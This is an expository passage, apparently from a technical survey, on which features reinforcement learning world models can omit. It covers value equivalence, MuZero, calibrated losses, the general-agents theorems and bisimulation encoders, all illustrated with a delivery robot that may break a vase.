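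Here $T^{\pi}$ and $\tilde T^{\pi}$ are the Bellman operators of the two models. A model is useful for planning if it is value equivalent to the real environment for the policies and functions that the planner uses.

Each added policy or function is a further condition, so the set of acceptable models can only shrink. With all policies and all functions, only the exact model remains. Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set shrinks when the agent already knows the rewards. The delivery task has four states and three actions, which makes 12 state-action pairs. For each pair, a model must give probabilities for four next states, and three of these are free because they sum to 1. An unrestricted model therefore has 36 free numbers. After adding $m$ policies and $k$ functions, the number of free dimensions is at most

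$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

The functions must be linearly independent. The policies must be independent in a similar sense, meaning roughly that none can be assembled from the others state by state. "Always Short", "always Long" and "always Wait" qualify, so $m = 3$, the most that three actions allow. The bound is then 24 for two functions, 12 for three and 0 for four. With only one policy, the bound never falls below 32, because nothing constrains the predictions for actions the policy doesn't take.

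Which functions the set contains matters as much as how many. For example, it might contain the value functions of the two policies "always Short" and "always Long". The first is 10 everywhere, so it adds no constraint beyond the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The second is 4.74 in the hall and 5.26 in the detour, so the model must predict the robot's place correctly. The only number left free for each of the 12 state-action pairs is the probability that the vase is intact afterwards. A model that meets these constraints could therefore predict that the vase breaks while the robot waits, or that a broken vase mends itself.

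Adding a function that is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken fixes all 12 of those numbers and leaves only the exact model. (The general bound would still allow 12 dimensions, because it does not use the fact that probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1.) Functions that do not depend on the vase could not have done this, however many were added, because no combination of them depends on the vase either. Grimm and colleagues prove that a value-equivalent model is also correct for every linear combination of the functions in the set, so adding such a combination changes nothing.

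Value equivalence is most useful in practice when a model's capacity is limited. A model might have room to predict the robot's position or the video on the screen, but not both. Maximum likelihood may select the video if it changes more, and planning then fails. Grimm and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood fit can miss a value-equivalent model even when the available models include one. They also collected transitions with random actions, fitted models by both methods, planned with each model and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. They varied capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrix. Models fitted for value equivalence gave better policies in a four-room grid world and a small catching game, with the largest advantage at the tightest restrictions. They also did better in a similar test with neural networks, where the task was to balance a pole on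 a cart.

### Proper value equivalence

Value equivalence for all functions is stricter than planning requires, since a planner only needs the functions that are the values of some policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, reach the weaker condition by comparing models after many Bellman updates instead of one. Repeated updates converge to the policy's value whatever function they start from, so in the limit the choice of functions drops out. A model is proper value equivalent to the environment with respect to $\Pi$ if

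$$\tilde V^{\pi} = V^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

A model can meet this condition even if its dynamics are very different from the real ones. The 2021 paper constructs examples in which every state leads only to itself and gives a constant reward. In such a model for the policy "always Long", a robot that starts in the hall stays there for ever and receives a reward of 0.474 per step, while one that starts in the detour stays there and receives 0.526. The values are 4.74 and 5.26, as in the real task. In a grid world, Grimm and colleagues compared routes in the real environment with routes in a model that was proper value equivalent for every policy. The model allowed diagonal moves that the real environment does not, but its errors cancelled out, so the values were still correct.

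Planning with such a model still loses no return. If a model gives the right value to every deterministic policy, then a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

Proposition 3 of the paper bears most directly on side effects. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Then a model may give $y$ arbitrary dynamics without changing these values. For any $y_0$, the proof uses a model that keeps the true rewards and the true transitions of $x$ but always sends $y$ to $y_0$. A Bellman update of $V^{\pi}$ averages over the values of the next states, and these values don't depend on $y$. The update therefore returns $V^{\pi}$ in the model just as it does in the environment, so each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value in both.

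In the delivery task, $x$ is the robot's location and $y$ is the vase's condition. A false model matches the task exactly, except that in the model Short never breaks the vase. The table compares values when the robot is in the hall and the vase is intact.

| Policy | Value in the real task | Value in the false model |
|---|---|---|
| Always Short | 10 | 10 |
| Always Long | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Long if intact, Short if broken | 4.74 | 4.74 |
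| Short if intact, Long if broken | 5.26 | 10 |

The policies in the top two rows ignore the vase, so the false model gives them the correct values, as the proposition guarantees. The third policy depends on the vase, but it never takes Short while the vase is intact, so the model's error doesn't affect its value from this state. The model gets the fourth policy's value wrong. In the real task, this policy takes Short once, breaks the vase and takes the long route from then on, so its value is $1 + 0.9 \times 4.74 \approx 5.26$. In the false model the vase survives, so the robot keeps taking Short and the policy's value is 10.

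The proposition's condition must therefore hold for every policy in the set, and one policy that responds to the vase is enough to break it. Including the fourth policy would even force the model to predict the breakage. Suppose the model has the right rewards and the right places, and that Short leaves the vase intact with probability $q$. Updating the true values with this model gives the intact hall a value of

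$$1 + 0.9\,\big[5.26\,q + 4.74\,(1-q)\big] \approx 5.26 + 0.47\,q$$

This equals 5.26 only if $q = 0$, which means that Short always breaks the vase.

Distractors, too, are irrelevant only for policies that ignore them. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example of $y$, but the value of a policy that takes Short when the screen is red and Long when it is blue depends on the screen. A model that had to predict the value of every deterministic policy would therefore need to track many features that no good policy uses.

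The delivery robot does not need a model that values every policy correctly. The false model gives the wrong value to one deterministic policy, but its best plan, taking Short every time, is also the best plan in the real task. Grimm and colleagues argue that the class of models correct for all deterministic policies is the largest that guarantees optimal planning when we know nothing else about the environment. Here we also know that neither the rewards nor the robot's movements depend on the vase, and under the bisimulation conditions that is enough to justify ignoring it.

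### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero at the research company DeepMind. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched through future board positions with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero replaces the simulator with three functions that it learns together:

- The representation function $h$ is the encoder, and its output is the latent state $z^0$.
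- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state: $(r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a value and a probability for each action: $(p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$.

For Atari games, the encoder takes the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues lengthened the history from AlphaZero's 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

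Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, starting from $z^0$. It repeats a three-stage simulation 800 times in board games and 50 times in Atari. In the selection stage, it follows the tree downwards, at each point taking the action with the largest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,p(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits, $Q$ is the average result of those visits (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), $p$ is the probability from the prediction function, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is large for actions that look promising to the prediction function but have few visits, so the search tries these as well. In the expansion stage, it applies $g$ and $f$ once to add a new latent state to the tree. In the backup stage, it adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the value at the end, and updates the averages.

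In the delivery hall, once the value estimates are accurate, simulations that begin with Short yield 10 and those that begin with Long yield at most 9, so visits concentrate on Short. MuZero then samples its real action with probabilities based on the visit counts. None of these steps requires information about the vase.

MuZero's search tree can include events that could not happen in the game. The search rules out illegal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prediction function to give low probability to moves that never occur in MuZero's games. The search can also continue past the end of a game.

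### How MuZero learns

MuZero trains on recordings of its own play. It takes a point $t$ in a recording, encodes the observations up to that point, and applies the dynamics function $K = 5$ times with the actions that it actually took. At each step it compares three predictions with targets from the recording:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\, r_t^k) + \ell^{v}(G_{t+k},\, v_t^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\, p_t^k)\Big] + c'\,\|\theta\|^2$$

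The reward target is the observed reward $u$. The target for the action probabilities is $\pi$, the share of visits each action received in the search. The value target $G$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the sum of the next $n$ discounted rewards plus the search's value estimate after those $n$ steps. The last term penalises large weights $\theta$.

The loss does not compare the latent states with anything. The recording includes the observations after time $t$, but within this five-step sequence they affect training only through the reward, value and policy targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that there is "no direct constraint or requirement" for the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the true state of the environment. If a robot trained this way always takes Short, its targets are a reward of 1, a value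 of 10 and the action Short, whether the vase is intact or broken.

The model was good enough for very strong play. In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, and across 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. It beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, which learned without a model, in 42 of those games. Planning helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, play with the learned model kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, though training had used about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero already played well there with a single simulation, which means just following its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts events correctly.

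### What the loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues argued in 2021 that MuZero's training approximately enforces proper value equivalence. For one policy $\pi$, they measure a model's error by starting from the true values, applying $K$ Bellman updates with the model and recording how far the values move. The error is 0 exactly when the model is proper value equivalent for that policy. Their result is

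$$\big\|V^{\pi} - (\tilde T^{\pi})^K V^{\pi}\big\|^2 \le C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell^{\mu}\big]$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\ell^{\mu}$ is a simplified MuZero loss with squared errors on reward and value.

The average squared error on individual samples is never smaller than the squared error of the averages, so a small loss implies small errors in expected reward and expected value at every step from 0 to $K$. The value error at step 0 is the difference between the agent's value estimate and $n$ real rewards followed by a later estimate. If the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the agent's estimate is within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$ of the policy's true value. The value error at step $K$ is the difference between the model's prediction after $K$ imagined steps and what happens after $K$ real ones, and the reward errors cover the steps between. Adding these contributions gives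 the bound.

The guarantee covers only the policy that generated the data. It weights errors by how often that policy visits each state, so extending it to all states requires assuming that the largest error in the value estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the average error. A robot that always takes Short never returns to the intact hall, so that state has no weight in the long-run average, and the assumption could fail there without affecting the loss. The derivation also leaves out the policy loss and treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's.

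In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues conjectured that MuZero performs well because its model must get many different functions right. MuZero predicts a probability for each of many ranges of value and for each action, and each of these outputs counts as a separate function. A larger set of functions leaves fewer acceptable models, but these functions further constrain how the model represents the vase only if the agent's returns or actions vary with the vase's condition.

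Training on more policies has a similar effect. The 2021 paper tested this by storing earlier versions of the agent's policy with their value functions, and adding a loss that trained the model to predict those values too. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount. In the delivery task, adding "always Long" to "always Short" would still not require the model to track the vase. Adding an early, half-trained policy could require it, if that policy's choices happened to vary with the vase.

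### When the loss itself is biased

The guarantee concerns averages, but training uses samples, so Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, asked whether minimising the sampled loss leads to the right model. They place IterVAML and MuZero in one family of losses, defined by the number of steps taken in the model, $m$, and the number of real rewards in the value target, $b$. IterVAML has $b = 0$ and MuZero has $b \ge 1$. They call a loss calibrated if every model and value function that minimises it also minimises the intended error.

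The losses fail this test when the model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its predicted next state at random. For IterVAML, let $\hat s'$ be a draw from the model and $s'$ an independent draw from the environment. The expected squared difference between their values is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s')] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat s')\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big)$$

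Only the first term measures the intended error. The model does not affect the last term, but training can reduce the middle term by making the model's predictions less varied than the real outcomes.

Suppose a clumsy robot leaves the vase intact with probability 0.7, and the next state is worth 10 with an intact vase and 8 with a broken one. If the model is correct, a draw from it disagrees with a draw from the environment with probability 0.42. Each disagreement adds the squared difference in value, 4, so the expected loss is 1.68. A model in which the vase always survives disagrees with the environment only 30% of the time, so its expected loss is 1.2. Training would therefore push the model towards predicting that the vase never breaks, even though breakage lowers reward.

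Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the model's own variance. The estimate requires at least two draws from the model for each real transition, but the agent doesn't need to repeat the real step. In the example, the subtraction lowers the correct model's loss to 0.84, below the other model's loss, which stays at 1.2.

MuZero's version has a further problem because it also trains the value function. It compares the value of the state the model sampled with a target from the state that actually followed, although the vase may be intact in one and broken in the other. On its own, this comparison gives the lowest loss when both states have the average value, 9.4. The value function would then no longer distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, even though the difference affects reward. The variance correction doesn't fully solve this problem, since it guarantees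 only that the average over predicted states is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a standard value-learning loss that uses no model steps.

The original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics function, which always gives the same output for the same latent state and action, so its predictions have no variance to reduce. Voelcker and colleagues classify its loss as calibrated. They also prove that a deterministic latent model can give the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random environment, if the state space is connected and the functions involved are continuous. For the clumsy robot, such a model could predict a latent state worth 9.4, which corresponds to neither an intact nor a broken vase. The model would then predict the value exactly without predicting what may happen to the vase.

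In experiments on 1,000 small random environments, the correction made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic and reduced value errors as randomness increased. In simulated control tasks, it clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on a humanoid and had less effect on a dog. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had reported that the theoretically motivated approaches to value-aware training performed poorly with deep networks, but Voelcker and colleagues found IterVAML stable with a modern latent model and as good as or better than the MuZero loss, although on the humanoid it also needed a self-prediction loss.

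### Permitted and actual omissions

Like DeepMDP's conditions, value equivalence allows a model to leave out the vase but doesn't require the omission, since the true model always qualifies. On data from a robot that always takes Short, an exact four-state model, the two-state model without a vase and the false model can all predict MuZero's targets perfectly. When they do, their losses differ only in the penalty on large weights.

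What a particular network drops must then depend on other things, such as its capacity and architecture. A small network that uses units to represent the vase has fewer for features that affect reward. MuZero's networks for board games and Atari are convolutional, with 256 image-like planes in each layer, which leaves ample room for details of the picture. The weight penalty favors dropping such details because it shrinks connections that don't help with any prediction, but a feature may survive because the network uses the same units for something else. For example, an encoder that detects obstacles in order to steer around them will probably respond to a vase. The order of training may also matter. If early value estimates happen to vary with the vase, the network may learn to detect it and continue to do so after the estimates improve.

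The encoder and the dynamics function can also differ in what they omit. The encoder receives a new image before every real move, so its latent state may contain the vase's current condition because the vase is in the image. The dynamics function must predict what Short does to the vase, and no term in MuZero's loss trains it to predict this accurately. A probe could then detect the vase in $z^0$ but decode it as still intact from the latent state that the model predicts after Short.

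## Theory: when competence requires a fuller model

The delivery robot's model can leave out the vase because the robot has a single reward, which doesn't depend on the vase. A household robot might receive a different instruction every hour, and some of those instructions would concern the vase. Value equivalence already suggests that more varied tasks require a fuller model, since each added policy or function leaves fewer acceptable models. Several theorems published since 2024 go further and show that a model of the environment can be derived from an agent's competence alone, whatever its architecture or training.

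Long before these proofs, in 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991, holding that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator acts deterministically. A policy that takes the same action in every state meets that condition. The robot that always takes Short has such a policy, which earns the highest possible return but contains no information about the hall.

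### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues replace the single reward with a large set of goals. The simplest goal is a set of states to reach now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also specify actions. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into alternatives, where completing any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

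The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. It counts as general up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if every goal $\psi$ of that depth or less satisfies

$$P(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

A failure rate of 0.5 means the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy. The definition concerns only performance and assumes nothing about how the agent works internally.

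The theorem states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the failure rate falls or the depth grows, and enough depth can make up for a high failure rate. For example, if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best success rate but does so up to a depth of about 1,700, its policy still determines a probability of 0.3 to within 0.05.

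### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof extracts each probability through a series of bets. Take the clumsy robot again, which breaks an intact vase with probability 0.3 whenever it takes Short, and suppose that a caretaker replaces a broken vase whenever the robot waits. The robot receives a goal with two alternatives. If its first action is Wait, it must then take Short past an intact vase ten times and break the vase at most $k$ times. If its first action is Long, it must do the same but break the vase more than $k$ times. The number of breakages follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of success:

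| $k$ | At most $k$ breakages | More than $k$ breakages | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Long |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Long |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wait |

An optimal agent switches to Wait at $k = 3$. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives 0.25 for ten tries. With 100 tries, the agent switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so its switching point gives a less precise estimate of the probability. Each try adds two to the goal's depth and the opening action adds one, so ten tries need a depth of 21. The proof uses only bets of this kind, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal of that depth.

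This procedure can miss rare events. If Short breaks the vase once in 100 tries, an optimal agent bets on "at most $k$" for every $k$ until the goal involves 69 tries, because with fewer tries the vase will more likely than not survive them all. Until then, the agent bets as it would if vases never broke. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents with limited depth or imperfect performance need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. An agent could therefore meet a demanding standard of competence with a model that omits a serious but infrequent accident.

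They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. Even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy gives no bounds on the transition probabilities. A robot whose goal is an intact vase at the next step only has to rank Wait above Short, and that ranking is the same whether Short breaks the vase every time or once in a thousand times.

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then ran a simplified version of the algorithm using only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, the figures were 0.155 and 0.031. Deeper goals helped little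 when the agent had seen too little of the environment to predict it.

The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though every group of agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour. But all these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their data, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

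### Guarantees for single transitions

Few real agents are equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect, deterministic agent that chooses actions from the current state and goal alone can keep its failure rate below a fixed level on goals of unlimited depth. One reason is that small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on one subgoal does only 37% as well as possible on a goal that repeats it 100 times. This result makes a uniform guarantee less plausible as a description of real systems, but it doesn't contradict the general-agents theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and allows the agent a memory.

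Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition probability, and they require a low failure rate on those goals only. Their bets offer a choice between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ occurrences. For the clumsy robot with ten tries, $r+1$ breakages are likelier than $r$ as long as the true probability exceeds $(r+1)/11$. An optimal agent thus switches at $r = 3$, and the estimate is $3.5/11 \approx 0.318$. For $n$ tries and a failure rate below 0.5, the error is at most

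$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For an optimal agent and ten tries, this bound is 0.045, while the earlier one is 0.145. This bound isn't always tighter, because its second term doesn't depend on the number of tries. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, the earlier bound is tighter beyond about 290 tries.

Before certifying a transition, an auditor also needs to know its true probability from a source outside the agent, or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. The algorithm accepts the transition only if that probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. The procedure could therefore confirm that a robot's model of the vase is right, but it could not uncover a side effect that nobody had measured.

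Poor performance is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. If a robot keeps breaking vases after instructions to spare them, it may have a wrong model, or it may plan badly with a correct one. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

Experiments by Lu and colleagues show that a single agent's model can be more accurate for some transitions than for others. In an environment with 20 states, the error on certified transitions fell as goals became deeper, but the error on uncertified ones stayed high at every depth. With the depth parameter set to 100, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier one. They then built a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at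 uncertified ones. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door, but often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper. Similarly, an agent can have an excellent delivery record and a poor model of what happens to the vase.

### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Competence can also mean pursuing one goal under many different conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies this case. Suppose a robot must decide whether to bring a broom into the hall. A cat sometimes knocks over the vase, a broken vase leaves shards, and the robot gets more reward if it brings the broom only when there are shards. Someone might remove the cat or replace the vase with a plastic one. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows about the change but cannot retrain.

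They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The network predicts both what one would observe without intervening and what would happen if someone intervened. For almost all tasks of this type, the optimal policies under every such change determine the whole network for the ancestors of the utility, which are the variables that directly or indirectly influence the agent's success. The proof works by mixing two changes at random and varying the proportions to find the point at which the best decision switches. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be undetectable.

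In the example, the theorem covers the cat, the vase and the shards. It doesn't cover the colour of the flowers in the vase, which is not an ancestor of the utility. More importantly for side effects, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence its success by changing the environment. Everything downstream of the decision then lies outside the set of ancestors. Side effects are downstream of an action by definition, so the theorem as proved covers none of them. If the broom scratches the floor, for example, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent models the scratches.

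Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to tasks in which actions work through the environment, since the assumption that excludes these tasks mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that addresses them, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. An extension that kept the restriction to ancestors would cover shards that reduce the robot's pay, but not a broken vase that has no effect on its pay. There are also exceptions among ancestors, such as shards that made each payment more variable without changing its average. These would not change the best decision, so the agent's policies might not reveal them.

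An agent needs more causal information to cope with changed conditions than to pursue many goals. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous features causes the other. If the vase breaks and an alarm sounds in the same step, an agent can pursue any goal involving both without modeling which caused the other. But it needs that information if it must also perform well after someone disconnects the alarm's sensor.

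### Hidden states, permanent damage and untested features

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that choose some actions at random, though for these agents the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. It also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

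In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) explains why hidden states cause difficulty. If the robot can't see whether the vase is intact, its chance of winning a bet is an average over both possibilities, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable results. Nayebi therefore asks which histories the agent's memory has to distinguish. One of his tests might be "turn round and see whether there are shards". If a crash makes shards much more likely, an agent that does well on such tests can't be in the same memory state after hearing a crash as after silence. This shows that the agent has to remember evidence about something it can't see, though it doesn't recover the hidden transition probabilities.

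Nayebi also requires only a low average loss across the bets. If the chances of success are 0.65 and 0.35, an agent that picks the worse option 10% of the time loses about 4.6% of the best achievable success rate. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, the same error rate loses about 0.4%. Performance therefore strongly constrains the model only where the two outcomes differ clearly in probability.

The general-agents theorem, its extension by Cifuentes, the certification of single transitions and Nayebi's result for fully observed environments all assume that the agent can reach any state from any other. The original delivery task violates this assumption because a broken vase stays broken, which is why the bets needed a caretaker. Nayebi describes the assumption as ruling out permanently isolated regions rather than realistic control problems. But permanent damage also occurs in realistic problems,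 including some of the side effects people would most want a model to predict.

Without the caretaker, the robot has one chance to break the vase, and a bet on a single try reveals only whether breakage is more likely than not. A different goal might reveal more by letting the robot choose between breaking the vase in one try and winning a repeatable lottery with a known probability. The winning probability at which the robot switched to the lottery would indicate the breakage probability in its model. The idea behind the existing proofs may therefore extend to permanent damage, but the proofs themselves don't cover it.

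The range of goals is a more basic limit. The bets in the proofs are about complete states, including the condition of the vase. If every goal instead concerned only the robot's position, the two-state model would give the correct chance of success for all of them, however deep, because the vase never affects that position in the original task. The theorem would then apply to the two-state version of the environment, and perfect competence would require only the two-state model. Nayebi states the general principle that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

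A goal can test a feature without naming it. If shards sometimes blocked the detour, success at reaching a given place would depend on the vase, and an agent competent at such goals would have to predict breakages. Features named in goals thus play the same part as reward does in bisimulation. Broader training makes it more likely that some goal involves the vase. (Agents built on pretrained language models may also have learned about vases from text.)

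### Modelling the vase and sparing it

In the original delivery task, even a perfect model of the vase didn't protect it, but a large enough loss of reward would. Suppose Short always breaks an intact vase, and the robot again has its usual reward, except that every delivery begun among shards earns $p$ instead of 1. Breaking the vase on the first delivery and taking Short from then on is worth $1 + 9p$. Always taking Long and preserving the vase is worth 4.74. The table shows how the choice depends on $p$, starting in the hall with an intact vase.

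| Pay among shards | Value of always Short | Value of always Long | What the robot needs the vase's condition for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.74 | Nothing |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 4.74 | Predicting value |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.74 | Predicting value |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.74 | Predicting value and choosing a route |
| 0 | 1 | 4.74 | Predicting value and choosing a route |

Breaking and sparing the vase have equal value when $p$ is about 0.415, and sparing it yields more reward only when $p$ is lower. When $p$ is 0.8, a robot with an exact model still breaks the vase and loses a fifth of the reward from every later delivery, because sparing the vase would yield less reward in total.

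A more patient robot would not behave very differently. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the threshold to 0.492, and it stays below 0.5 however patient the robot is. The long route halves the number of deliveries, so the robot can earn more by sparing the vase only if shards reduce the income from each delivery by more than half. With a discount factor below about 0.62, the robot would break the vase even if doing so meant it could never earn anything again.

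A robot that spares the vase to protect its income may still have an inaccurate model. At a pay of 0.3, it makes the right choice as long as its model puts the probability of breakage above about 0.34, although the true probability is 1. It also spares the vase only because breakage lowers its pay, so if someone began sweeping up after every breakage and pay no longer fell, the best policy would be to break the vase.

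General agents have an advantage here because their instructions can refer to things they model. In the version of the task with a caretaker, an agent that meets the 2025 definition would carry out "deliver ten parcels without breaking the vase" nearly as reliably as possible. If the instruction were only "deliver ten parcels", the same agent could break the vase every time and still complete the task. Richens and colleagues emphasise that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. They suggest that people could extract these models to check an agent's plans for safety. Extraction by bets works only if the agent accepts goals about the vase and pursues them competently, which a robot trained on a single fixed reward cannot do.

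Competence at many goals therefore requires the model to include a side effect only when two conditions hold. First, some required goal must involve the affected feature, or the change must alter the agent's later chances of success. Second, the effect must be frequent enough, or the goals deep enough, for mistakes about it to reduce performance. Otherwise the model may omit the effect, however harmful it is.

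## Controlled experiments: encoders trained to ignore distractions

Theory can establish what an encoder may discard without losing return, but experiments are needed to find out what a trained encoder does discard. Researchers have tested this mainly with distractors. They take a control task that agents can already learn, add noise or a moving picture unrelated to the reward, and compare returns with and without it. Many of these experiments use the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of tasks in which agents learn to make simulated bodies run, balance or reach. The agent receives either camera images or a list of measurements of the body. Researchers can replace the plain background of the images with a video, or add random numbers to the list. The physics and the rewards stay the same, so a fall in return comes from the addition.

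Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, showed why a video can lower returns so much. They trained Dreamer, a world model that learns by reconstructing images, to make a simulated cheetah run, using networks of half, normal and double size. Size barely mattered with a plain background, but with a complex one, returns were much lower and rose with network size. Running requires the same information in both cases, so they concluded that the background was taking up capacity the model needed for the cheetah.

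Many of these benchmarks fit a formal setting called the exogenous block MDP, which Efroni and colleagues introduced in 2021. The hidden state has a task part $s$ and a noise part $\xi$, and every observation determines both. The two parts change separately:

$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,P(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

The reward depends only on $s$ and the action. A video playing behind a robot meets these conditions, since the robot and the video can't affect each other. A vase that the robot can break doesn't meet them, because whether it is intact at the next step depends on the robot's action. In this setting the vase has to count as part of $s$, although no reward depends on it.

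### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between latent states match the bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and by where they lead. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats five steps:

1. The agent encodes the latest images, acts, and stores the result.
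2. It draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each step $i$ with a randomly chosen step $j$.
3. It updates its policy and value estimates with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The errors in value also adjust the encoder.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss below.
5. It updates a small model $\hat P$ that predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution.

The encoder's loss is

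$$J(\phi) = \big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - D_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad D_{ij} = \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j) + |r_i - r_j|$$

The term $\|z_i - z_j\|_1$ adds up the differences between the two latent vectors, coordinate by coordinate. The target $D_{ij}$ estimates how far apart the vectors should be, from the two rewards and from $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$, the small model's predictions for steps $i$ and $j$. $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians, so the agent doesn't have to solve a transport problem. When training adjusts the encoder, it holds the target fixed.

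In the delivery task, suppose a batch pairs an image of the hall with the vase intact and one with the vase broken, and the robot took Short both times. Both steps give a reward of 1 and lead to the hall with a broken vase. If the latent model is accurate, the target is 0, and the loss is the squared distance between the two latent states. Training therefore pulls them together, and the latent state no longer encodes whether the vase is broken.

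Zhang and colleagues compared DBC with other methods on three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the body, DBC's returns held steady while the other methods' returns began to fall. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than the rest. An encoder trained with the circles also worked on video that was not in its training data.

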